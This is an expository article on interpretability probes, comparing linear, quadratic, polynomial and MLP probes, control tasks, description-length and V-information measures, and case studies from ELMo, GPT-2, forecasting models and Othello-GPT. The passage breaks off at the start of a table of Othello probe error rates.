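# Linear, Quadratic and Higher-Degree Probes: What Each Can Show About a Model's Internal Representations

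## What a probe is, and three things its success can mean

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a request is harmful. Training the probe does not change the network. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes linear probing, the most basic kind, as one of the simplest and most widely used ways to extract a concept from a language model. Probes are also used in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) contributed to the probes that now check requests to Gemini, Google's language model, for attempted cyberattacks.

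A high probe score is fairly easy to get and harder to interpret. The network may represent the property in a form that its later steps use. Alternatively, the probe may have computed the property itself from information that the network never combines. Which explanation is more likely depends a good deal on the functions the probe can fit.

### Training a probe on hidden states

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer holds one list per token. That list is the token's hidden state at that layer, and its entries are also called activations. The network's designers fix the length of the list, d, and 4,096 is a common choice for a model of about seven billion parameters. A hidden state h is a point in a space of d dimensions.

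To train a probe, a researcher gathers labelled inputs, runs the network on them, saves the hidden states at one layer and fits the probe to predict the labels from those states. The network's weights do not change during the fitting, so the activations are called frozen. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of their model and made 1,000 passes over the training data, minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows quickly when the probe gives a wrong label high probability. They used separate prompts for training, for validation (where they set the score above which the probe flags an input) and for the final test.

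The held-out test is essential because hidden states have so many dimensions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports linear probes on Chameleon-7B, a text and image model whose hidden states have d = 4,096 dimensions. The probes used only 500 examples, 250 from a spatial navigation task and 250 from a Boolean expression task. Unless 500 points in 4,096 dimensions line up in some special way, a flat boundary can split them according to any labels, even random ones. Perfect accuracy on the training examples would therefore not be evidence that the hidden states encode the difference between the tasks. The experiment used five-fold cross-validation, which fits the probe on four fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been used for testing.

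Accuracy is a misleading measure of a probe's success when one class is rare. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a probe that labels every request harmless is 99% accurate. Many studies therefore report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, however rare one class is.

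### Probe families and the price of each degree

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that looks for the best mapping from activations to features, under constraints on the mapping's functional form. The set of functions that satisfy the constraints is the probe family. The smallest family in common use contains the linear probes, whose score is a weighted sum of coordinates plus a constant:

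w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The probe answers "yes" when the score is positive. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary, and the weight vector w is the direction at right angles to it. A quadratic probe may also multiply coordinates by one another:

hᵀAh + w·h + b

The term hᵀAh is the sum of all products hᵢhⱼ, each weighted by the entry Aᵢⱼ of the matrix A. The boundary can now curve or enclose a region. The score of a polynomial probe of degree n is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of at most n coordinates, with repeats allowed. The linear probe is the case n = 1, and the quadratic probe is the case n = 2.

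The number of coefficients in a full polynomial of degree n is C(d+n, n), the number of ways to choose n things from d+n. The formula follows from a small trick. Add a dummy coordinate that always equals 1, and every term becomes a product of exactly n factors drawn, with repetition, from d+1 coordinates. There are C(d+n, n) such draws. For d = 4,096 the count climbs steeply:

| Degree | Formula | Coefficients |
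|---|---|---|
| 1 | C(4,097, 1) | 4,097 |
| 2 | C(4,098, 2) | 8,394,753 |
| 3 | C(4,099, 3) | about 11.5 billion |

Nearly all of the 8.4 million coefficients at degree two belong to products of two different coordinates. At degree three, the probe has more coefficients than a seven-billion-parameter model has parameters. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give the same count, multiplied by k for a probe with k outputs, and conclude that unrestricted high-degree probes soon become impractical. One way to reduce the number of coefficients is to use low-rank polynomials, which build the highest-degree term from a few products of linear scores.

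An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer. With one such layer, its score is A₁·ReLU(A₂·h), where A₂ is a matrix that produces several weighted sums of the hidden state, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and A₁ takes a weighted sum of the results. With 64 units in the hidden layer and d = 4,096, it needs only about 262,000 weights. But a wide enough MLP can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, which no polynomial family of fixed degree can do, so a low number of weights does not imply a weak family. MLP probes are also less predictable to train. Fitting a linear probe with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The same is true of a full polynomial probe, because its score is still a weighted sum of fixed terms, in this case products of the hidden state's entries.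 Fitting an MLP probe is not a convex problem, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points varied a lot, especially the nonlinear ones.

### Four points that no line can separate

A hidden state needs only two coordinates to represent a property that a quadratic probe can read and a linear probe cannot. Suppose the hidden state is h = (a, b), where a and b are each +1 or −1, and the property is whether a equals b. The opposite property, that exactly one of the two is +1, is the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"). Reversing the sign of a probe for either property gives a probe for the other.

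No linear score w₁a + w₂b + c can be positive on both "equal" points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative on both "unequal" points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The scores on the "equal" points are w₁ + w₂ + c and −w₁ − w₂ + c, which sum to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The scores on the "unequal" points are w₁ − w₂ + c and −w₁ + w₂ + c, which also sum to 2c, so c would also have to be negative, a contradiction. The product ab is +1 on both "equal" points and −1 on both "unequal" ones, so a quadratic probe can separate them with that term alone.

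| a | b | Property | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | equal | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | equal | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | unequal | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | unequal | −1 |

A well-placed line can still classify three of the four points correctly, but training will not produce that line. When the four points are equally common, cross-entropy is lowest with all weights at zero, so the probe gives every point the same score. Lee and Kondor observed this when they placed the four combinations in a 64-dimensional space with a random affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift). The linear probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, where chance is 0.5. The full quadratic probe reached 1.000 in all five runs. The extra dimensions did not help the linear probe because an affine map leaves the four points on a single plane.

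If the network itself computed ab and stored it as a third coordinate, a linear probe could read the property with weights (0, 0, 1). The hidden state would contain no more information than before, since ab can already be computed from a and b.

### Alain and Bengio's thermometers

Alain and Bengio (2016) started from that difference between information and convenience in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, the paper that gave probes their name. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces the method to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for words. Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers. They attached a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to each layer, where W holds one weight vector per class and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. They compared these classifiers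 to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without disturbing it.

Alain and Bengio wanted to measure linear separability, which is how well a flat boundary at each layer could already sort the images into the classes that the whole network learns to predict. On ResNet-50, a standard network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error on held-out images fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block, and it almost never rose along the way. The error fell even though no layer can hold more information about the image than the layer before it, as implied by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. To explain this, Alain and Bengio compared a picture of a lion with a raw dump of the image file. The dump contains more information, but only the picture lets a person recognise the lion quickly enough to escape.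 On their account, a network's work is largely to turn information into a form that its last layer, a linear classifier, can use.

"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" calls multi-layer probes premature, mainly because they give up convexity. It also reports that a probe can do well on an untrained network. In a small digit-recognition network with random weights, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% as it moved from the pixels into the network. A probe's success at some layer therefore does not by itself show that training put the property there.

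### Present, accessible and used

A successful probe can support three claims of different strength. A property is *present* if some function, however complicated, could recover it from the hidden state. It is *accessible* to a given probe family if a function in that family can recover it. It is *used* if the network's output depends on it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put presence and accessibility on one scale. For a family V of predictors, let H_V(y | h) be the lowest average loss (measured as −log of the probability assigned to the right answer) that any member of V can reach on a property y when it sees h, and let H_V(y) be the lowest it can reach without seeing h. The usable information is the difference:

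I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

If V contains every possible function, usable information corresponds to presence and equals ordinary mutual information, the standard measure of what one variable reveals about another. With a smaller V, it corresponds to accessibility. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which completely determines the plain text but is almost useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. Decrypting the message increases the usable information without adding any mutual information. Alain and Bengio's deeper layers can be easier to read for the same reason. With unlimited data, enlarging V can never raise the lowest achievable loss, but with a finite sample, the guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove for their estimate gets looser as V gets more complex.

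Information can be present in a hidden state, and accessible to a probe, without the network using it. Suppose the network outputs a from the two-coordinate hidden state (a, b). A linear probe can read both a and b, but the network uses only a. Whether a equals b is also present, but only a probe of degree two or higher can read it, and the network doesn't use it either. If the last step output the product ab instead, the network would use whether a equals b, even though no linear probe can read that from this hidden state.

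Trained networks show the same gaps. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny language models on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), where the model has to close each bracket with the right partner. A probe could estimate from the hidden state how many brackets were open at a given point, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Yet erasing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy, so the model did not need the count in the place where the probe found it. The model relied instead on a single link in its attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on the hidden states of others, from the closing bracket back to its partner. Blocking that link cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random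 link. Further experiments in the paper indicate that the directions the probe used also help to steer the attention, so calling the bracket count "unused" would be slightly too strong.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states of object patches with those from another image flipped the network's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those patches. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but the swap no longer affected the answer. Belinkov's review explains that such mismatches can occur because the network and the probe are trained separately, and the probe's training doesn't use the network's output. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing the hidden state during a run and observing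 the effect on the output.

### The linear representation hypothesis

One argument for using linear probes by default comes from neuroscience. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) points out that if a linear decoder can read something from a brain region, a single downstream neuron with enough connections could read it too. Artificial networks also build each layer largely out of weighted sums, so a linear probe computes roughly what one unit in the next layer could. Information that a linear probe can read is therefore easy for the network to use, but the network may also use information that a linear probe can't read, since later layers can form products and other combinations.

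The stronger idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store features as directions in the space of hidden states. Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separated two claims that researchers had tended to conflate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines the strong form as the claim that all features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form as the claim that some are. Smith thought the evidence for the weak form was good but the strong form was speculative, and in a later review of the essay wished the title had said that the strong feature hypothesis "is wrong". Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They consider the weak form too loose for any result to refute.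 They propose testing the hypothesis separately for each stated model, layer, feature and dataset, and distinguishing the claim that a feature is linearly readable from the claim that the network uses it.

How to interpret a linear probe's failure depends on which form is true. Under the strong form, if a linear probe has enough good training data and still cannot find a feature, that is evidence that the network does not use the feature at that layer. Under the weak form, the network may still use the feature but represent it in a way that only a larger probe family can detect.

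## Part-of-speech tagging and the control task

Much of the debate over whether a successful probe has read a property or computed it has used part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. A linear probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model that processes a sentence in both directions, picks the right tag out of 45 for about 97% of words. But many English words nearly always have the same tag ("the" is a determiner wherever it appears), so a probe could score well by recognising each word and recalling its tag from the training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how well a probe can score through this kind of memorisation.

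### How the control task works

Hewitt and Liang gave each probe a second task with the same hidden states and the same 45 tags, but with no linguistic content. They built it as follows:

1. List the word types in the corpus. A type is a distinct word, such as "run", and each occurrence of it is a token.
2. Draw one tag at random for each type, using the tags' real frequencies, so that common tags stay common.
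3. Label every token with the tag drawn for its type, whatever the context. If "cat" drew the adverb tag, "cat" is an adverb in every sentence.
4. Train a fresh probe of the same family on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.

Hewitt and Liang created the random tags after ELMo's training, so ELMo was not trained to represent them. A probe can learn them only by identifying the word from its hidden state and memorising that word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that were not in its training sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe with low selectivity can memorise so well that its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence of how the network organises language.

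### Linear, bilinear and MLP probes compared

The experiments used hidden states from ELMo's first layer and about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-made grammatical annotations. The MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
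| Tagging | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Finding a word's parent | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding a word's parent | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Finding a word's parent | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. ELMo's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while the MLP has about 1.07 million. Nearly all of that extra capacity went into memorising the random tags. The linear probe also reached a high accuracy on the random tags, 71.2%, and Hewitt and Liang note that it too has a significant capacity to memorise.

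The other task is to predict each word's parent in a dependency grammar, which links, for example, an object to its verb. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: its parent is always itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The bilinear probe gives each candidate parent j of word i the score h_jᵀAh_i, which multiplies coordinates of one hidden state by coordinates of the other, so it is a polynomial of degree two in the concatenated states. A linear probe would choose the same parent for every word in the sentence, because its score would be u·h_j + v·h_i, and the second term is the same for every candidate.

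The MLPs predicted real parents more accurately than the bilinear probe, by 3.3 and 4.9 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that an MLP may sometimes be the better choice. But the MLP with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the arbitrary rules than on real parents, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence that ELMo represents syntax.

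Shrinking the probes made them more selective. With only 10 hidden units, the one-layer MLP still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Restricting the linear probe to 10 dimensions raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not make the tagging MLPs more selective. It lowered the two-layer probe's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

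Probes with almost equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where the treebank tags "rental" as an adjective. The linear probe was better at recognising singular proper nouns. The MLP tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP combined separate cues for plurals and proper nouns into a distinction that was not in ELMo's representations. This is a hypothesis from reading through the errors, but it illustrates how a probe could build a feature that the network lacks.

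Neither score shows whether ELMo uses parts of speech when it predicts words. One way to test that is to remove the part-of-speech information from the hidden states.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between reading a representation and learning a task. On their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information a hidden state R carries about a tag T. They measure this as mutual information:

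I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before we see the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We cannot compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss gives an upper bound, because it equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, so deliberately choosing a weaker probe makes the estimate worse.

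If no two words in different contexts ever receive exactly the same hidden state, then some function, however complicated, can recover the whole sentence S from the hidden states. This assumption is mild, since hidden states are points in a continuous space and there are only countably many sentences. By the data processing inequality, the hidden states cannot carry more information about the tags than the sentence they are computed from. Since the sentence can also be computed from the hidden states, it cannot carry more information than they do, so the two amounts are equal. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, on their own definition, looking for syntax in a network's hidden states is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

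Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task. The best possible probe for it is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They question this goal, since people also learn words by memorising them. They think the error with proper nouns is a reason to use a stronger probe, since stronger probes make fewer mistakes overall.

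The mathematics is sound, but it leaves out what most people want to learn from a probe. If we judge representations only by the information they contain, all layers that keep their inputs distinct score the same, and a network with random weights scores the same as a trained one. The result cannot explain why a small probe succeeds on one layer and fails on another, or why one arrangement of the same information might be more useful to the network's next layer. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously, and say they do not attempt it themselves.

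Their experiments had the same problem. They trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and compared BERT, a language model from Google, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's hidden states carry at least as much information about the tags as fastText's vectors, since they determine which word is present. But the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the tags was 0.36 bits per word with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The true uncertainty cannot be higher with BERT, so the probes must have missed information in its hidden states.

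### Paying for complexity in bits

Later work on ease of extraction mostly penalizes a probe's complexity instead of forbidding it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) does this by treating probing as a problem of sending messages. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send it. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and a label with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits. But Bob can decode the message only if he has the same probe, so the total must include the bits needed to get the probe to him.

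The *online code* accounts for the probe's complexity without sending its weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and its training procedure. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until Bob has the full set.

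Suppose there are 800 labels with two equally common classes, and compare labels that follow a simple rule with labels that the probe has to memorise word by word. The costs in this example are invented:

| Labels in the block | Labels the probe has trained on | Cost per label, simple rule | Cost per label, memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 bits | 0.9 bits |
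| 200 | 200 | 0.2 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 400 | 400 | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
| **Total: 800** | | **210 bits** | **350 bits** |

By the last block the probe predicts both sets of labels equally well, so a test at that point would show no difference. The code for the memorised labels is still 140 bits longer, because the probe needed more examples to predict them that well. If a probe trained on all 800 labels also uses 0.1 bits per label, it could encode the whole set in 80 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the difference between the online code and those 80 bits as the number of bits needed to describe the probe itself, which here is 130 for the simple rule and 270 for the memorised labels.

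Their other method, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to send the weights as well as the labels. Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a prior, a probability distribution over the weights. The further the trained weights are from the prior, the more bits Alice needs to send them. A weight takes few bits if its exact value hardly matters. Training also removes units that save fewer bits on the labels than they take to send.

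Voita and Titov used both codes to rerun Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with the two-layer MLP. With 45 tags and no probe, each of the roughly 950,000 training labels takes 5.49 bits to encode. The first block held 0.1% of the labels, or about 950, and the blocks grew until the last one held half the data. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word embedding, which doesn't use context. The accuracies are from the test set.

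| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by less than 6 points, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags, because the embedding identifies the word, which is all the control task requires, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. The code for the random tags is still much longer. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

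The variational code supported the same conclusion and reduced the size of the probes automatically. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Code length also separated trained networks from untrained ones better than accuracy did. In another tagging experiment, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy, which fell only to 95.7% when Voita and Titov replaced all the weights above the embedding with random ones. The online code grew from 192 to 294 kbits.

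### Accuracy and complexity on two axes

A description length depends on what Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour some probes over others. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but a different architecture or training procedure can still change its length.

*Pareto Probing* trains many probes on each representation and plots their accuracy against their complexity, instead of adding the two into one score. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. Pimentel and colleagues summarise a frontier by the area under it over a fixed range of complexity, which they call the Pareto hypervolume. They advise researchers to publish the curves along with this number.

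For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which is easier to control during training. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels across individual tokens and measured how many the probe could memorise. This shuffling removes all structure from the labels, whereas in Hewitt and Liang's control task a word keeps the same random tag everywhere, so a probe can apply what it has memorised to new sentences.

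The results show the danger of simply preferring the weakest probe. When the probe's complexity was tightly limited, the best representation for tagging was a one-hot vector, which has a separate coordinate for each word in the vocabulary and encodes only the word's identity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, and a one-hot vector supplies that in the form easiest for the probe to use. The higher scores of one-hot vectors therefore do not show that they encode more grammar than BERT.

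Pimentel and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the task. Looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data is right 86% of the time in English and 87% in Finnish, so tagging leaves little room to measure what a network encodes about context. Linear probes were also almost as accurate as MLPs on tagging.

They then tried dependency parsing, in which the probe must work out the structure of the whole sentence. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for a random vector per word. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but was slightly behind fastText in Marathi, the language with the lowest scores for most representations. Hewitt and Liang had found a similar pattern, with the stronger probe gaining almost nothing on tagging but several points on finding each word's syntactic parent. A small gap between probe families can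 therefore mean that the task is too easy to reveal a difference.

### V-information as a fixed budget

V-information, the usable information defined by Xu and colleagues, handles probe complexity by fixing the probe family V in advance. In the earlier example, where the property is whether the coordinates a and b are equal, the uncertainty before seeing the hidden state is 1 bit. The best linear probe cannot reduce it, so the linear V-information is 0. A quadratic probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the quadratic V-information is 1 bit. If the network stores the product ab as a third coordinate, the linear V-information also rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information is 1 bit with or without that coordinate.

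Some familiar scores measure V-information. Suppose the property is a number, and V contains predictors that output a bell curve of fixed width, centred on a linear function of the hidden state. Xu and colleagues show that the V-information then equals R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains, multiplied by the variance of the property. Reporting R² for a linear probe therefore already involves choosing a family of predictors and measuring the information usable by that family.

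V-information also explains the Turkish result in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, where BERT scored below fastText, better than mutual information does. BERT cannot fall below fastText if the scores estimate mutual information, but it can if they measure what MLPs of limited size can use, because a hidden state can contain a word's identity in a form that is harder to use than fastText's vector. The limited training data may also have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

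V-information allows probe families to be compared on one scale, because the extra bits that a quadratic family gains over a linear one measure what the added degree can read. It does not determine which family to choose. *Pareto Probing* makes a similar comparison of complexity, but its axes depend on the chosen measure of complexity, and its accuracy scores do not reflect the probe's confidence. V-information is still in use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as an "observer-relative" generalisation of Shannon's information and also uses a version that scores single examples. An example's score is negative if the model would have predicted it better by ignoring the input.

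### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, because the network has no information about the random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested that assumption on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They ran the real tagging task and a control task on the trained model and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity, it should have been about the same on both models.

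They compared an MLP and a linear classifier with their own method, which has no separate classifier. It adds the word to be tagged after the sentence and trains a prefix of 200 vectors to get GPT-2 itself to produce the right tag, while keeping GPT-2's weights fixed.

| Method | Trained GPT-2: real / control (%) | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real / control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
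| Linear | 89.56 / 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 / 35.76 | 3.08 |
| MLP | 94.01 / 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 / 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Prompting | 94.28 / 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 / 7.66 | 5.48 |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the weights were random, and for prompting it fell by 67 points. The two ways of checking how much a probe learns by itself gave opposite results for prompting. On the trained model, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. On the random model, its tagging accuracy was barely above the 12.58% that comes from always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

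In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second, and 75.7% on a version whose recurrent layers were untrained. Hewitt and Liang attributed such differences to how easily a probe can identify the word from each layer, and used them to argue against ranking layers by tagging accuracy alone. Leaving the layers untrained made memorising easier in ELMo but harder in GPT-2, probably because the untrained ELMo kept its trained word embeddings, while the random GPT-2 had no trained weights.

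Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probe families on the same hidden states. If the hidden states also differ, a change in selectivity may come from the grammar in them or from how easily the words can be identified from them. Some of the 4.5-point gap between the linear and MLP probes on the real tags may likewise come from the MLP's better input. The linear probe used only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP used a learned mixture of all the layers above the embedding.

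### Linear and MLP probes side by side in 2025 and 2026

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) extended the comparison to newer models. They probed 25 language models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, for two properties of words in six languages: inflection, such as past tense or plural, and lemma, the dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). They used a linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units.

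For inflection, the linear probe's accuracy was mostly between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer, and the MLP was barely more accurate. In the comparison across languages, the MLP's advantage was 0.01 to 0.05 for some model families and zero or slightly negative for Qwen2.5. Selectivity was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so memorising word types does not explain the accuracy.

The results for lemmas are hard to interpret. Selectivity was near zero, and Li and Subramani give conflicting accounts of which probe did better. They write in one passage that the MLPs had higher accuracy overall, and in another that the linear probe led by 0.2 to 0.5 in all model families. A lead for the linear probe would not prove that lemmas are stored linearly, because an MLP that must distinguish thousands of lemmas using only 64 hidden units cannot reproduce every linear probe. Li and Subramani also shifted hidden states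 along directions for inflection, but they measured the effect on the probe's predictions and not on the text that the models produced, so their experiments do not show whether the models use those directions.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models written descriptions of someone turning left and right in a room, and probed for the direction the person ended up facing. MLP probes were more accurate than linear ones, though the paper does not report by how much. With both kinds of probe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images and text, did better than the text-only LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy rose up to layer 20 and then fell. A linear probe may be enough for a study that only needs to rank models or layers, even when a stronger probe could recover more information.

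The clearest figures come from time-series models rather than language models. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated series from known rules, ran them through nine forecasting models, and probed the hidden states for the number that governed each series, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. They scored each probe by dividing its correlation with the true value by that of an estimator with extra knowledge of the rule, so a score near 1 means the probe did about as well as the estimator.

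Across 63 combinations of model and rule, the linear probes had a median score of 0.982. Nearly all the low scores were for oscillations and for seasonal patterns, in which each value depends on the value one season earlier. MLP probes raised the median by 0.046 for oscillations and 0.029 for seasonal patterns. The linear scores for oscillations ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, so a gain of 0.046 leaves most of the shortfall unexplained.

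The difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses was clearest for the slope of a trend. Linear probes scored above 0.99 on eight models, but when the researchers changed the slope of the input, three of those models' forecasts moved in the wrong direction. On the ninth model, Google's TimesFM 3, the linear probe scored only 0.37, and an MLP probe did not recover the slope either. Yet the model's forecasts responded almost exactly as they should, scoring 1.01, where 1 matches the reference forecast. TimesFM 3 evidently uses the slope, in a form or a place that neither probe could read.

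## Reading the board from an Othello-playing network

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher trained it on the wrong label. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In 2022, its makers found that linear probes could not tell the black discs from the white ones, and concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. The following year, a linear probe trained with different labels read the board from the same network almost perfectly.

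### A network trained only on moves

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all trapped discs change colour. A player with no such move has to pass.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional hidden states to predict the next Othello move from the moves so far. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, and the network was given no rules, no board and no information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another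 copy trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Predicting legal moves is much easier with a record of the board, but the network would have to compute that record itself. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and a disc can flip many times in a game. A conventional program would update the board after every move, but a transformer has to compute each board position in a fixed number of layers.

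### Probing for black and white

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe and an MLP probe with one hidden layer to classify the square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates in per cent for the trained network and for a copy with random weights.

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
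|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
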